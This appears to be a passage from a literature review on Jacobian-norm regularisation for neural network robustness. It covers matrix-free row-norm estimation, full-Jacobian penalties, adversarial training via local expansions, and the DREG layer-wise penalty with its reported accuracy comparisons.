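Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, penalise only the longest row of the Jacobian, which is the gradient of the most sensitive class score. They show that an earlier power method for computing this row's length can fail even on the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, where it returns 1 instead of 2 in about 30% of random starts. Their method estimates the length of every row from random projections, picks the row with the largest estimate and computes its length exactly. They report better accuracy on new images than with the penalties of Hoffman and colleagues and Roth and colleagues, but their adversarial tests are on recommender systems.

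*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) leaves out of its penalty the response along the input itself, a direction that only scales the whole image. *ROAD* (2026) trains image generators with the full Jacobian penalty, applied to the network that scores the generated images at many positions. Penalising only the gradient of the average score would miss changes that cancel out, such as one output rising by 1 while another falls by 1.

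The main difficulties are still how much computation these methods need and how far from the input they apply. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports that a Jacobian penalty stabilises explanations of which pixels influenced a decision, but requires substantial computation. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the repeated attack steps of adversarial training with a local expansion of the network that needs only one forward and one backward pass. The expansion describes only the linear piece around the input, so it cannot follow the loss into the next piece, whereas projected gradient descent can.

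The layer-wise penalty returned in June 2026 with *DREG* (Martnishn, 2026). Its formula is the CAE's closed form, applied to every layer of a classifier and averaged:

(1/L) Σ_l Σ_j φ′(z_j)² ‖W_j‖²,

where L is here the number of layers, l runs over the layers, j over the units in each layer, and φ′(z_j) is the slope of a unit's activation function at its input z_j. Martnishn compared it with four other regularisers and with no regularisation in 960 training runs, using four activation functions, eight data sets and small fully connected networks.

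DREG had the highest average accuracy, at 76.70%, compared with 76.55% for dropout, 76.36% for a penalty on the loss gradient and 76.27% without regularisation. Its lead over dropout was not statistically significant. DREG's largest gain, 1.29 percentage points over the average of the alternatives, came on a small MNIST training set with 40% of its labels corrupted.

Martnishn also reports that accuracy fell less from "clean" to "messy" data with DREG than without regularisation. This is poor evidence that DREG makes a classifier less sensitive to input changes, because some of the messy data sets are different tasks and the messy version of MNIST corrupts labels instead of images. The experiments included no adversarial attacks, and Martnishn cautions against extending the robustness results to such attacks.
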